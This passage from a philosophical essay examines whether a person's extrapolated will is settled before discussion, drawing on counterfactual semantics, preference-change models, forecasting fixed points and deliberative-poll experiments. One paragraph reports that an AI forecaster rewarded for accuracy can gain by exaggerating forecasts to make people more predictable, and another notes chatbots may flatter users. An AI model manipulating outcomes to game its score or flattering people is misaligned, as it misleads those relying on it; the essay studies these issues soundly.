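Most of these philosophers treat information as a fixed stock of facts and experiences, and ask whether an adviser could absorb it and in what order. But people in a discussion also add to this stock when they come up with a concept, an objection or a reason that nobody had put into words. For example, one woman says she left her job because of her nerves. Another asks why she calls it nerves when her boss caused it, and a third wonders whether the employer should pay the doctor. The third woman might never have thought of this if the second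 had stayed at home.

Discussion makes path dependence a more serious problem. An adviser working alone may read two books in either order, but she reads both in the end. In a discussion, an early remark may lead to others that nobody would otherwise have made, so two groups can end up considering different reasons. More time may not fix this, because people do not know which remarks they have missed.

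Discussion may ease Sobel and Rosati's worry that no single adviser could know what every life is like, because people who have lived different lives can question one another. A woman who sued her employer and a woman who kept quiet can each describe what it was like and correct the other's idea of it. Each still has only the other's testimony to go on and must judge it from her own point of view. But people could actually make such a judgement, while an adviser who has lived every life may be impossible.

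Carlsmith considers a version of this idea in which many copies of a person argue, trade and vote until they reach a conclusion. He asks what rules the copies would follow and doubts that anyone could pick the best rules without relying on values that the copies are supposed to work out. The same question applies to Habermas's rules, although Habermas claims that people already accept them when they argue in earnest. Even if he is right, those rules protect everyone's freedom to speak but leave much about the conversation undecided.

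### Would a fully informed Wood have had the concept?

Whether Wood had a settled will in 1974 depends partly on whether her informed self would have had the concept of sexual harassment. On Brandt's version, she probably would not have. The science of 1974 had no such category, and although anyone who asked could have learned of some of the incidents, nobody had yet grouped them under that name. Her informed self might have known about every one of them without seeing what they had in common.

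Loeb objects to this kind of limit because it would make a person's good change with the science of her day, even if nothing about her had changed. It would be odd to say that a workplace free of harassment became good for Wood in the spring of 1975 because a few women in Ithaca had named sexual harassment.

Railton's version has no such limit. The fully informed version of Wood knows everything about herself and her circumstances, which might include what women would say at the speak-out the following May. In that case, she has the concept because other women worked it out in discussion. The account then relies on that discussion to determine what she would have wanted without it.

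Suppose the account instead gives her every concept that anyone could form. She now has "sexual harassment", but also a concept that covers only physical touching, one that includes being passed over for one's looks, one that treats the whole matter as a form of violence, and countless others that no one would ever use. She has to decide which to use in describing her own life, and this is Velleman's problem again. Giving her only the best concept would require a standard for the best, and the women in Ithaca were arguing about what that standard should be.

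A realist about social facts has a good reply. Before 1975, men with power over women's jobs were already making sexual demands, and women who refused were losing their jobs. A careful observer could have noticed this pattern, as a chemist can identify a gas that nobody has named.

This seems right about the central cases. It helps explain why women in Ithaca and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who disagreed about the causes and the remedy, could use the same term. It is less convincing about borderline cases such as Susan Madar's complaint that employers passed her over for her looks, because including her complaint partly means deciding what women should be able to demand. Without a discussion, a fully informed Wood could therefore have had the core of the concept, but perhaps not a settled view of which borderline cases it covers.

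### "If they had talked"

A claim about what Wood's extrapolated will was in 1974 is a counterfactual, such as "if the women had held an admissible discussion, Wood would have wanted to go to court". Robert Stalnaker, in a 1968 paper, and David Lewis, in his book *Counterfactuals* (1973), developed the two standard theories of such claims. In both theories, we consider the possible worlds (complete ways things could have gone) in which the women hold the discussion, and look at those that are otherwise most like our own.

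On Lewis's theory, the claim is true if Wood wants to go to court in all the closest of these worlds, and false if she does not in even one of them. (His full definition also covers cases in which worlds get closer without limit, so that none is closest.) Suppose that some of the closest discussions end with Wood wanting to go to court and others with her preferring a telephone hotline. Then it is false both that she would have wanted to go to court and that she would not have. It is true only that she might have.

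On Stalnaker's theory, what Wood would have wanted is what she wants in the single closest world. When several worlds are tied for closest, Stalnaker uses a method called supervaluation, which considers every way of breaking the tie. A claim about what she would have wanted is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise indeterminate. So if the discussion ends differently in the tied worlds, it is indeterminate whether Wood would have wanted to go to court. It is still true that she either would or would not have wanted to, because this holds however we break the tie.

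Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories give different verdicts on a standard example. Georges Bizet was French and Giuseppe Verdi was Italian. Making Bizet Italian would change history about as much as making Verdi French. On Lewis's theory, it is therefore false that if they had been compatriots, both would have been Italian, and also false that both would have been French. On Stalnaker's theory, each claim is indeterminate.

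The choice between the theories matters less than it may seem for someone trying to extrapolate Wood's will. Both theories make the claim that Wood would have wanted to go to court true when all the closest discussions lead to that want. When only some do, the claim is false on Lewis's theory and neither true nor false on Stalnaker's, but neither result is evidence that Wood opposed the courts.

A defender of extrapolation can try to avoid ties by appealing to closeness. Farley's class met in Ithaca, so a world where Wood talks to Farley's students is closer to ours than one where she talks to activists from Cambridge. Perhaps one kind of discussion is closest and has a definite result. But then Wood's extrapolated will depends on where she happened to live, which has nothing to do with her values. A woman in Massachusetts with the same job, history and feelings about them would have had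 a different extrapolated will.

Closeness also gives little guidance about ideal conditions. In an admissible discussion, the professor must be free to take part, and Wood must be able to contradict him without fear for her job. Many changes could have made this possible, such as a strong union, a private income or a different employer. None is obviously the smallest, and each could bring different people and arguments into the discussion.

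### The determinist's reply

A determinist may deny that any of this shows a real indeterminacy. Given the state of every woman's brain, the order in which they speak, the temperature of the room and everything else, the laws of nature allow only one ending. If we cannot say what that ending would be, it is because we know too little about the discussion we have in mind.

She is right that each fully specified discussion has one outcome, if the laws are deterministic. But many different discussions would meet the ideal conditions. The conditions require that anyone may speak, but they leave open whether Wood speaks before the woman from the rape crisis centre and whether anybody has slept badly. An extrapolator who chooses these details will get a definite answer, but someone who chooses differently may get another without breaking any of the conditions.

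If determinism is true and the women are in fact going to meet, there may already be a fact about what Wood will want afterwards, and a forecaster who knew enough could work it out. The only remaining problem for this particular meeting would be prediction. But the forecast would cover only one discussion, and other admissible discussions might lead Wood to want something different.

Followers of Habermas have a stronger reply, that the discussions are not over yet. If one group wants to sue and another wants a hotline, they still have reasons to give each other. They would continue the discussion together, and only the views that survived every further objection would count. This would remove any disagreement that arose because one group had not heard the other's arguments, but not one between people who have heard all the same arguments and weigh them differently. The result may also depend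 on which group presents its case first. The idea of a free discussion does not guarantee that groups will converge if they talk for long enough, and whether they do is partly a question for experiments and numerical models.

### Which wants are settled beforehand

The argument so far suggests a fairly exact test of whether a want is settled before any discussion takes place. *W*(*d*) is the set of things Wood would want at the end of a discussion *d*. A want is settled in advance if it belongs to *W*(*d*) for every admissible *d*. If it belongs to *W*(*d*) for only some admissible discussions, the ideal conditions leave it open.

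Wood's wish for the professor to stop almost certainly passes, because she already had it and it is hard to think of an argument that would lead her to give it up. Some wants she did not yet have may also pass. Whether the women understood her treatment as violence, as sex discrimination or as an intolerable working condition, they would probably have wanted the state to pay unemployment benefit to someone who quit because of it. If so, this want was settled in 1974, even though Wood had never expressed it. Habermas's point about interpreting needs with others does not show that every want a person acquires in discussion was unsettled until then.

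Her preference for the courts over a hotline is less likely to pass the test, and so is her view about whether Madar's case should count. Both depend on how the women understand the problem, which could vary from one admissible discussion to another. The test does not establish how many of anyone's wants fall into each group.

Almost any want can pass the test if it is described vaguely. Every version of Wood might want "something done", but Cornell could not have acted on that. The shared wants have to be specific enough to guide a decision, and the most specific ones are often rejections. Carlsmith points out that people who can't agree on a voting system may all reject one that would make everyone lose horribly. Similarly, women who disagreed about lawsuits could all reject the department's reason for refusing Wood's claim.

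The test also depends on which discussions are admissible. If the conditions require the women to begin with legal remedies, more discussions will end in court and more of Wood's wants will count as settled. But whoever adds that requirement has already taken a side. Looser conditions avoid this bias and leave fewer wants settled. This matters a good deal for any proposal that a machine should act only on the results that the discussions share.

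### Discovering a will or creating one

If every admissible discussion would lead Wood to the same want, then the women discover something that was already true of her when they hold one. They could have discovered it another way, and a forecaster could have discovered it before they did. If different admissible discussions would lead her to different wants, then the women help to create her will by holding one, because it settles which of several possible wills she has.

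People in a discussion may not be able to tell whether they discovered a want they already had or formed a new one. Angela Faust said she realized what was happening to her when she listened to other women, and that is how a discovery feels. But she might have felt the same if another group had led her to a different conclusion. The reader of Carlsmith's novel is equally sure that she has learned something. To find out whether a want was discovered or created, a person would have to know how other discussions would have gone, and they can't learn that from attending just one.

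Lewis's theory counts every world as closest to itself. Suppose the women hold an admissible discussion and Wood comes out of it wanting to go to court. In that world it is true that she would want to go to court if they held one, no matter how many other discussions would have ended differently. In a world where they never meet, the same claim may be false. Holding the discussion can therefore make a claim about her extrapolated will true merely because she reached that preference, even if her reasons could have led her to a different one.

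A created want need not be arbitrary. Oswald Schwemmer requires that people see their changed desires as fulfilling their original ones, which still rules out many results. Wood could have come to want a lawsuit or a hotline and seen either as an answer to what had happened to her at Cornell, but she could hardly have seen a transfer to the professor's own office that way. Carlsmith also thinks a choice that creates a person's values differs from picking between two identical tins in a shop, because the person is not indifferent between the options. He admits he has no complete account of such choices.

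A person also does not always approve of the will she ends up with. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she stays single. Wood could similarly have wished she had joined the hotline if she had joined the lawsuit, and the lawsuit if she had joined the hotline. Her preferences after the discussion would then be no stable guide to which discussion was better for her.

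Carlsmith goes further than the test above. He thinks a person may reject a result even when every idealization agrees on it. A friend of his was upset to think that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that this would be one more fact about the friend, who could still decide how to respond to it. The shared result is still definite, because there can be a fact about what someone would want even if she is free to reject it.

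Most discussions probably involve both discovery and creation. Wood learned from Farley's group that she was not alone, which was already true, and helped decide what to demand, which was probably still open. Someone trying to predict in 1974 whether she would favour the courts might have needed to know which meeting she would attend.

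## Formal models of how discussion changes preferences

Which meeting Wood attends makes no difference if she hears the same reasons at each, remembers all of them and weighs them in the same way. In a formal model, a theorist can drop these conditions one at a time and see whether the result changes. But theorists have worked less on deliberation than on ways of combining people's preferences into a collective decision, as List notes in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (2017).

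### Preferences that follow from reasons

Economists usually treat a person's basic preferences as fixed. She may change her mind about an action when she learns what it would lead to, but not about which final outcomes are better. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) instead suppose that her preferences depend on which properties of the options she attends to, so they can change when her attention shifts.

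Dietrich and List give the example of choosing a cake. A person who attends only to sweetness prefers any sweet cake to any that isn't sweet, and does not care which of two sweet cakes is healthier. If she attends only to health, she prefers the healthy cakes. If she attends to both, she might put a sweet and healthy cake first, then one that is only healthy, then one that is only sweet. A single ranking of combinations of properties, which they call her weighing relation, explains her choices in all three cases.

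Let *M* be the set of properties she attends to, and let *M*(*x*) be the properties in *M* that option *x* has. She prefers *x* to *y* if and only if her weighing relation ranks *M*(*x*) above *M*(*y*). The set *M* can change from one situation to the next, but the weighing relation stays the same.

Dietrich and List derive this structure from two conditions. First, a person is indifferent between two options if they don't differ in any property she attends to. Second, if she starts to attend to a property that neither option has, her preference between them does not change. They prove that anyone who meets both conditions chooses as if she had one weighing relation. The proof assumes that if she could attend to either of two sets of properties, she could also attend to only the properties that are in both sets.

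A shift of attention can reverse a choice even when nobody learns anything new. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player who attends only to her own payoff does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If she also attends to the other's payoff and adds the two together, cooperating gives a total of 4 instead of 3 when the other cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 when the other defects. Her weighing relation still ranks a larger total above a smaller one. A conversation that only reminded her of the other player could have changed her choice.

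Attending to more properties is not always an improvement, though. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he expects that inside he would notice everything tempting about wine and want to drink it. An extrapolator who made him attend to every property of wine would undo his effort. Someone has to decide which properties his idealized self should attend to, because his weighing relation does not determine this.

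A forecaster using the model needs to know which sets of properties the person could attend to, which situations would lead her to attend to each, and how she weighs them. Dietrich and List leave the second question to psychologists. Their model therefore shows what someone would prefer once a discussion has drawn her attention to certain reasons, but not which reasons those would be.

### When the order of speaking matters

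Suppose a women's group has enough money for a lawsuit or a telephone hotline, but not both. Three reasons come up, and every member gives them the same weights:

- Reason *a* is that a court could make an employer pay compensation. It counts 3 for the lawsuit.
- Reason *b* is that a hotline could help a woman the same evening. It counts 2 for the hotline.
- Reason *c* is that callers could stay anonymous. It also counts 2 for the hotline.

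If the members keep every reason in mind, they choose the hotline by 4 to 3. The order of speaking cannot change this, because their preference depends only on the reasons they have in mind at the end, which are the same in every order.

Now suppose each member remembers only the last two reasons she heard. If the order is *a*, *b*, *c*, she has forgotten about compensation by the end and prefers the hotline by 4. If the order is *b*, *c*, *a*, she remembers *c* and *a* and prefers the lawsuit by 1. She ends up preferring the hotline in only two of the six possible orders, the two that begin with *a*. A group that let chance decide who spoke first would therefore choose the lawsuit two times in three, although every member would prefer the hotline if she remembered all three reasons.

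If experiments show that the order of speakers affects the preferences of real groups, a defender of extrapolated will can easily reply that this may be only because people forget things. Forgetting is a human limit, and better conditions would remove it. Path dependence caused by forgetting would make an extrapolated will harder to observe, but the will would still have a definite content.

The answer does not work if some discussions never produce reason *c*, because even people with perfect memory can remember only the reasons that someone gave. Suppose a member thinks of anonymity only because another mentions that reporters attend trials. The group chooses the lawsuit by 3 to 2 if nobody makes that remark, and the hotline by 4 to 3 if someone does.

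The order in which someone hears the reasons might also change how much weight she gives them. If she hears about compensation first, she may come to see the whole matter as a debt that employers owe, and then count *b* and *c* as only 1 each. With all three reasons in mind, she would choose the lawsuit by 3 to 2. Dietrich and List rule this out by keeping the weighing relation fixed. They allow the force of one reason to depend on which others a person attends to, but the same final set of reasons must always give the same preference. Habermas would probably object, since he thinks people can revise the values by which they judge what they need, and assuming fixed weights excludes that part of his claim.

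### Extrapolating people before or after they talk

The same weights show what can go wrong when someone extrapolates each person's will separately and combines the results. Ana knows only reason *a*, and Ben knows only *b* and *c*. If an extrapolator gives each more time and a clearer head but no new reasons, Ana wants the lawsuit by 3 to 0 and Ben wants the hotline by 4 to 0, so their wills appear opposed. If they had told each other their reasons, both would have chosen the hotline by 4 to 3.

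With a third person, the extrapolator can get a clear answer that is wrong by everyone's standards. Cleo, like Ana, knows only reason *a*. A vote among the three separate wills favors the lawsuit two to one, but all three would choose the hotline after pooling their reasons. Adding up the strength of their preferences also favors the lawsuit, by 6 to 4, because the extrapolator counts reason *a* twice, once for each person who knows it.

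Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, call this mistake overcounting widespread evidence. It is one of three failures of voting that they expect successful deliberation to reduce. Another is the neglect of evidence that matters mainly in combination, as when one person knows that a key opens a certain cupboard and another knows what is in it. But they also find four kinds of case in which deliberation makes the majority less reliable. They study how likely a majority is to be right, which assumes that there is a correct answer, and a choice between a lawsuit and a hotline may not have one.

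Someone who favours separate extrapolation can reply that Ana's extrapolation was incomplete. A fully informed Ana would also know *b* and *c*, so it would not matter whether the extrapolator combined people before or after informing them. This is correct if the extrapolator already has a full list of reasons to give her. But if Ben would think of *c* only in reply to something Ana said, the extrapolator has to work out their exchange to complete the list. Arbital's summary of CEV has each person consider more arguments but does not explain where those arguments come from.

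*CEV*, a forum post on coherence versus extrapolation, recommends the opposite order, which is to find humanity's common will first and then extrapolate it. The post argues that a Marxist and a libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way but would build very different worlds if they had complete power, so the further they are extrapolated, the less they will agree. But if Ana, Ben and Cleo settle on a common will by majority before pooling their reasons, they start from the lawsuit, which each of them would give up after hearing the others. A commenter on the post expects extrapolation to make agreement easier, because people have tended to cooperate more over time.

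The model allows for both outcomes. If Ana gave reason *a* a weight of 5, she would still want the lawsuit after hearing everything Ben knew, by 5 to 4. Pooling reasons removes only disagreements that arose because people had different reasons, and it can also create new disagreements. With these weights, if Ana and Ben had both started with *a* alone, they would have agreed on the lawsuit until somebody mentioned the hotline's advantages.

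### Announcing a forecast

So far the forecaster has taken no part in the discussion. But Habermas's rules allow anyone to introduce any assertion, including a prediction of how the discussion will end. If people react to the prediction, they may make it false. For this reason, the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible in general.

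Two 1954 papers replied to this kind of worry: one by Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist, about election polls, and *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, about prices. Both rely on a theorem about fixed points, which are values that a function leaves unchanged.

Suppose a forecaster announces that a share *p* of a large group will back the hotline, and that a share *f*(*p*) does so after hearing this. Her forecast is correct if *f*(*p*) = *p*. If *f* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump, at least one correct forecast exists. The difference *f*(*p*) − *p* cannot be negative at *p* = 0 or positive at *p* = 1, so it must equal zero at some *p* from 0 to 1.

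For example, let *f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*. Three members in ten would back the hotline even if the forecaster said that nobody would, and more join as the forecast rises. The only self-confirming forecast is 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. If she announces 0.3, the real share is 0.45. If she could run the vote again and announced 0.45, the share would be 0.525, with each repetition halving her error.

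This shows that a correct public forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole function, including how far people will believe her. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events are those of private prediction, which a forecaster faces even if she tells nobody the result.

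If *f*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³, three forecasts are self-confirming: 0, 0.5 and 1. In this group, people tend to follow the majority they expect. If the forecaster announces that nobody will back the hotline, or that everybody will, the forecast comes true. An announced even split also comes true, but that forecast is fragile, because announcing 0.4 would produce a real share of about 0.35. Since all three forecasts would be accurate, she cannot use accuracy to choose among them, and her choice decides what the group will do.

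Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and those who do the opposite "hermits". Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers who avoid the road they expect to be busy are hermits. Palacio-Vera finds that if everyone in a group is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can be possible even when a correct private one is not.

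This effect can occur even in an ideal discussion, where only reasons move people, because the number of supporters can itself be a good reason. A hotline needs volunteers to answer the telephone, so a sensible woman may back it only if she expects enough others to do so. Habermas's conditions allow her to take that into account. If a forecast alone gave people no reason to change their minds, *f* would be flat and there would be just one self-confirming forecast.

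Critics also questioned whether *f* is continuous. In a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, John Barrow objected that the theorem Simon used does not apply to choices, because choices are discrete. In a group of ten, the real share can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so it can only change in jumps. In a large group whose members react at different points, the jumps are small and a nearly correct forecast may still exist. No forecast is nearly correct if everyone backs the hotline when the forecast is below half and nobody does otherwise. The 1982 article *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues more broadly that Simon's proof depends more on assumptions about society than on mathematics. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not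 exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

A forecaster can get around the jumps by choosing at random among several prediction rules. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how she can learn to make forecasts this way that are right on average, however people react. In the group that always defies the forecast, she could announce 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. The real share would be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so over many votes both the forecasts and the results would average 0.5. She would still be badly wrong about every vote, which makes the method a poor guide to a discussion that people will hold once.

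Perdomo also proves that a self-confirming forecast can be the least accurate one available. For example, suppose the announced chance that Ana will back the hotline is *p*, and the real chance is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If the forecaster announces 0.5, the real chance is also 0.5, and the expected squared error is 0.25, larger than for any other announcement. Announcing 0 or 1 gives no error, because Ana then does what the forecaster said.

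A forecaster who is rewarded for accuracy therefore has a motive to make people more predictable. Two posts about AI forecasters address this problem. The first, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, states its main result in its title. A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, rewards honest forecasts when the forecast has no effect on the event. Suppose that Ana's real chance of backing the hotline is again 0.3 + 0.5*p*, where *p* is the announced forecast. The honest forecast of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24. If the forecaster announces 1, the real chance is only 0.8, but the expected error falls to 0.2, so the forecaster scores better by exaggerating. The second post, *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* by Treutlein and Hudson, describes a training method that does lead an AI to self-confirming forecasts, but it would not determine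 which one the AI chooses when there are several.

In all these models, people react to a number. None represents what people say to one another, so they cannot show how a group might come up with a third option while debating the forecast.

### Predicting a discovery

Habermas thought Karl Popper's view of arguments about values too narrow, but Popper gives him some support on this point. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because new knowledge strongly influences what people do and nobody can predict by rational methods what people will come to know. His reason for the second premise, quoted in the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*, is that we cannot know today what we will find out only tomorrow. The difficulty of predicting the concept of sexual harassment is an instance of this general problem.

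Popper's conclusion applies only to the parts of the future that depend on new knowledge. A forecaster might still have predicted that the women would find a name for their experience, even without knowing what the name would be or what it would cover. That guess would have been reasonable but too vague to show what they would demand.

A more ambitious reply is that a forecaster can predict a discovery by running the process that leads to it. Someone with a calculator can tell you the answer to a long multiplication before you finish working it out. Similarly, a forecaster with a good enough model of the women could simulate their discussion and identify the new concept before the real women had met.

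Popper held that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. His argument still allows a forecaster to predict what other people will discover by simulating their discussion, and attempts to run such discussions with language models are one example. She cannot skip the discovery, because it takes place in her simulation. But she could in principle predict the discovery of a new concept this way, at least for one fully specified discussion.

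She would need many runs to find out whether the result was settled in advance. Ten reasons can come up in 3,628,800 different orders, even if each comes up only once and nobody interrupts. If she tried a sample of these orders and nearly all ended with the same demand, she would have fairly good evidence of a settled will. If half ended with the lawsuit and half with the hotline, further runs would only make her estimate of the split more exact.

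The simulated women would also have to be able to invent new ways of describing their experience. Dietrich and List's model doesn't allow this, because the theorist lists in advance every property a person might attend to. The model does distinguish properties by how people describe them. In Dietrich and List's example, the candidates who are at least fifty years old may be exactly those with at least twenty-five years of political experience, but a voter can care about one description and not the other. The model can therefore represent a woman who goes from describing her trouble as nerves to describing it as harassment, as long as both descriptions are on the list. A theorist who drew up Wood's list in 1974 would probably have left out harassment. If he added it a year later, he could explain her change of mind, but he could not have predicted it.

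The standard theory of learning does no better. In that theory, a person updates probabilities she already gives to every outcome that matters, so, as Dietrich and List note, she cannot have been unaware of any of them beforehand. To treat the women's discovery as ordinary learning, a theorist would have to suppose that each woman already had the concept and merely thought it unlikely to apply.

Even if a theorist in 1974 had put the new description on the list, he would have needed to know how much weight Wood would give it against her wages, her privacy and her wish to be left alone. He could not have learned this from her earlier choices, because she had made none of them with that description in mind.

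## Experiments with people who deliberate

A theorist who cannot work out how people would weigh a new description of their lives can bring some of them together to discuss it and then ask them. Political scientists have often done this with deliberative polls. They survey a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues write in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010) that ordinary polls measure the opinions people have, while deliberative polls measure those "they would hold if they knew and thought more". The latter is very close to the definition of an extrapolated will.

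In a deliberative poll, the organizers treat the final views of a few hundred people as an estimate of what a whole public would think after similar discussions. The estimate is good only if another sample, or the same people in different small groups, would have reached roughly the same views.

*Deliberative Distortions?*, an article on what can go wrong in such groups, treats deliberation as a matter of degree, with an unattainable ideal like Habermas's at the top of the scale. Deliberative polls rank fairly high because moderators try to make sure participants consider the arguments on each side, and random assignment seats people with others they would rarely meet. But the organizers choose the questions and the experts, and most of the people affected are not there. Participants also fill in the final questionnaire separately and do not have to agree on anything, even when a decision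 depends on the result, as the decision about two unfinished nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori in South Korea did in 2017.

### How much people change their minds

In March 2002 Farrar and colleagues held a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Participants discussed whether to expand, maintain or end passenger flights from the region's airport, and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses. The researchers interviewed 1,032 people by telephone, and 133 came to the weekend discussions. About a third of these participants had been to graduate school, compared with an eighth of local adults.

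To measure support for tax sharing, the researchers took each person's average rating of two non-compulsory schemes and subtracted her rating of local control, for a score from −1 to 1. The average score rose from −0.115 before the poll to 0.241 at the end, so on average participants went from slightly preferring local control to preferring sharing. Their views on the airport changed less. On a similar scale, their preference for expanding flights over ending them fell from 0.540 to 0.434.

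A forecaster who assumed that nobody would change their mind would have done fairly well on the airport but badly on the tax, where she would have named the wrong winner. At the start, state incentives for towns to share would have beaten every other option in a straight vote, but by the end a voluntary agreement among the towns would have done so.

Farrar and colleagues think the two issues differed mainly in how much attention they had already received. In the year before the poll, the region's main newspaper ran 74 articles on expanding the airport and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. They offer two possible explanations for why people change little on a familiar issue. Good public debate may already have brought most people close to the views they would hold with full information. Alternatively, people may be entrenched far from those views because the debate has been bad, and a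 weekend may be too short to move them. A want can therefore be stable without being settled in the sense that every admissible discussion would lead to it.

People also learn a good deal at these events. In New Haven, the share of factual questions participants answered correctly rose from 37 to 59 per cent. In *Considered Opinions* (2002), a study of deliberative polling in Britain, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell found that the participants who knew most at the end tended to have changed their views most.

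More recent polls have covered national issues. America in One Room, in 2019, brought together more than 500 randomly selected registered voters to discuss five of them, as Lerner, Siu and Bradburn describe. Later polls covered climate and energy in 2021 (962 people), voting and democratic reform in 2022 (582), and, in 2023, how chatbots should behave (393 Americans, in a forum for the technology company Meta). In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) re-examined 65 questions from these four polls. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points. This change is real but small, and most of the division between the parties probably remained.

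Averages can also conceal a lot of movement. If half the participants move up two points and the other half move down two, the average doesn't change. This may not matter for predicting what a whole public would decide, but it does for extrapolating one person's will.

### Agreeing on what the choice is about

Discussion may change how people's preferences fit together even when it does not bring them to the same conclusion. The three options for the New Haven airport fall naturally into a line, from ending flights through maintaining them to expanding them. Someone who most wants expansion would normally rank maintaining flights second and ending them last. A person who ranks expansion first and ending flights second does not fit the line. When everyone's ranking fits a single line, their preferences are single-peaked.

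This matters because single-peaked preferences rule out cycles in majority voting. Suppose a third of a town ranks three options *x*, *y*, *z*, another third ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*, and the rest *z*, *x*, *y*. Two-thirds then prefer *x* to *y*, two-thirds prefer *y* to *z*, and two-thirds prefer *z* to *x*. The town has no majority will, and whoever chooses which pair to vote on first can decide the result.

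In any large group a few people's rankings will not fit on the same line as the others', so Farrar and colleagues measured *S*, the largest proportion of participants whose rankings fit one line. On revenue sharing *S* rose from 0.52 to 0.80, and on the airport only from 0.77 to 0.81. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean had devised the measure for a study of several deliberative polls, published in 2013. They found that the people who had learned most accounted for most of the increase, and that the increase was smaller on issues that had already received a lot of attention.

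Their results also suggest that discussion tends to reduce agreement on the ranking itself, even as people come to share an idea of which options lie between which others. This helps anyone who wants a majority decision that doesn't depend on the order of votes, but it is less encouraging for coherent extrapolated volition, which needs people to want the same things.

### Talk or information

Besides talking, the participants read briefing papers, listened to experts and had time to think, so these results do not show that talking changed their minds. One careful person could do the other three things alone. If those account for the change, a monological idealization might give the same result.

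In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Goodin and Niemeyer found some support for this in a citizens' jury on an environmental question in Australia. A citizens' jury is a small panel of members of the public who hear evidence on an issue and then discuss it. The jurors changed their attitudes more while taking in information than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer conclude that much of deliberation takes place inside people's heads, and that democratic theorists have overrated discussion.

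The order of events weakens this conclusion. The jurors received the information first, so it may already have produced changes that the discussion could have produced on its own. They also knew that a discussion was coming, and expecting to defend their views to eleven strangers may have changed how they thought about them. Landemore and Mercier, in *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, defend discussion by appealing to the theory that people reason mainly to argue with one another. If that theory is right, people who reason alone will tend to collect support for what they already think, and need someone who disagrees to make them look for faults in it.

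Farrar and colleagues tried to separate the causes by experiment. They divided their participants at random into two halves. On Saturday morning one half discussed revenue sharing while the other half discussed the airport, and in the afternoon they swapped. Everyone answered the questionnaire before the weekend, after the morning session and at the end. The average scores for sharing over local control were:

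| | Before the weekend | After the morning session | End of the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing first | −0.153 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| Airport first | −0.074 | −0.086 | 0.232 |

Both halves had received the same briefing papers and the same chance to talk to family and friends, but by Saturday lunchtime only those who had discussed revenue sharing had shifted their views on it. The others shifted theirs once they had discussed it too. On the airport, the half that discussed it first shifted by 0.168 and the other half by 0.085, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

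So the sessions changed people's views on the tax. The cause may still have been information, because each session combined a small-group discussion with a chance to question experts. In the half that covered revenue sharing first, correct answers to factual questions about it rose from 24 to 64 per cent by lunchtime, compared with 27 to 34 per cent in the other half. The experiment isolates the effect of attending a session from that of preparing at home, but it can't show how much of that effect came from hearing experts and how much from hearing neighbours.

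In *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, Westwood (2015) recorded, for each small group at a nationally representative event, who spoke to whom and how well they justified their arguments. People's opinions tended to change when another participant engaged with them directly and gave a well-justified argument. Westwood attributes the change to persuasion rather than to people refining their views as they learned more. This is the best evidence here that other participants matter. But Westwood did not assign the arguments at random, and people who are ready to change their minds may draw better arguments from those around them.

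Hewitt and colleagues replaced the other participants with a chatbot. They recruited 4,088 Americans online, assigned each person one of twelve topics from the four recent polls, and had them chat with one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. The conversations on the topics lasted ten minutes on average. Afterwards, about 44 per cent of the people who had discussed their topic said the chatbot had changed their views.

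Across the 65 questions, people tended to move in the same direction as participants in the deliberative polls. An association this strong would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.02 for the America in One Room questions and 0.01 for those on chatbots), and the researchers found no such association in the control group. The six models had similar effects, although people liked some of them much more than others.

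This gives some support to monological idealization, since ten minutes with a chatbot that supplied facts and arguments had part of the effect of a weekend with other people. But a chatbot is hardly a solitary mind, because it was trained on the writing of a vast number of people, which may include the arguments people make at deliberative polls. A tendency across 65 questions is also weak evidence about any one of them.

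Disagreement fell in the deliberative polls but not after the chatbot conversations. The standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread, fell by about 0.13 in the polls. After the chatbot conversations it rose by 0.11 on the America in One Room questions and by 0.10 on the others, although the rise was not clearly larger than in the control group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had narrowed in the polls, hardly changed (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter people by agreeing with them more than a political opponent would, but they did not test this. A forecaster who relied on these conversations would have had some success predicting the average but would have missed the narrowing of the gap between the parties.

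Hewitt and colleagues also left out questions on subjects such as immigration, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Even an accurate account of what people would think after a discussion can go out of date within a few years.

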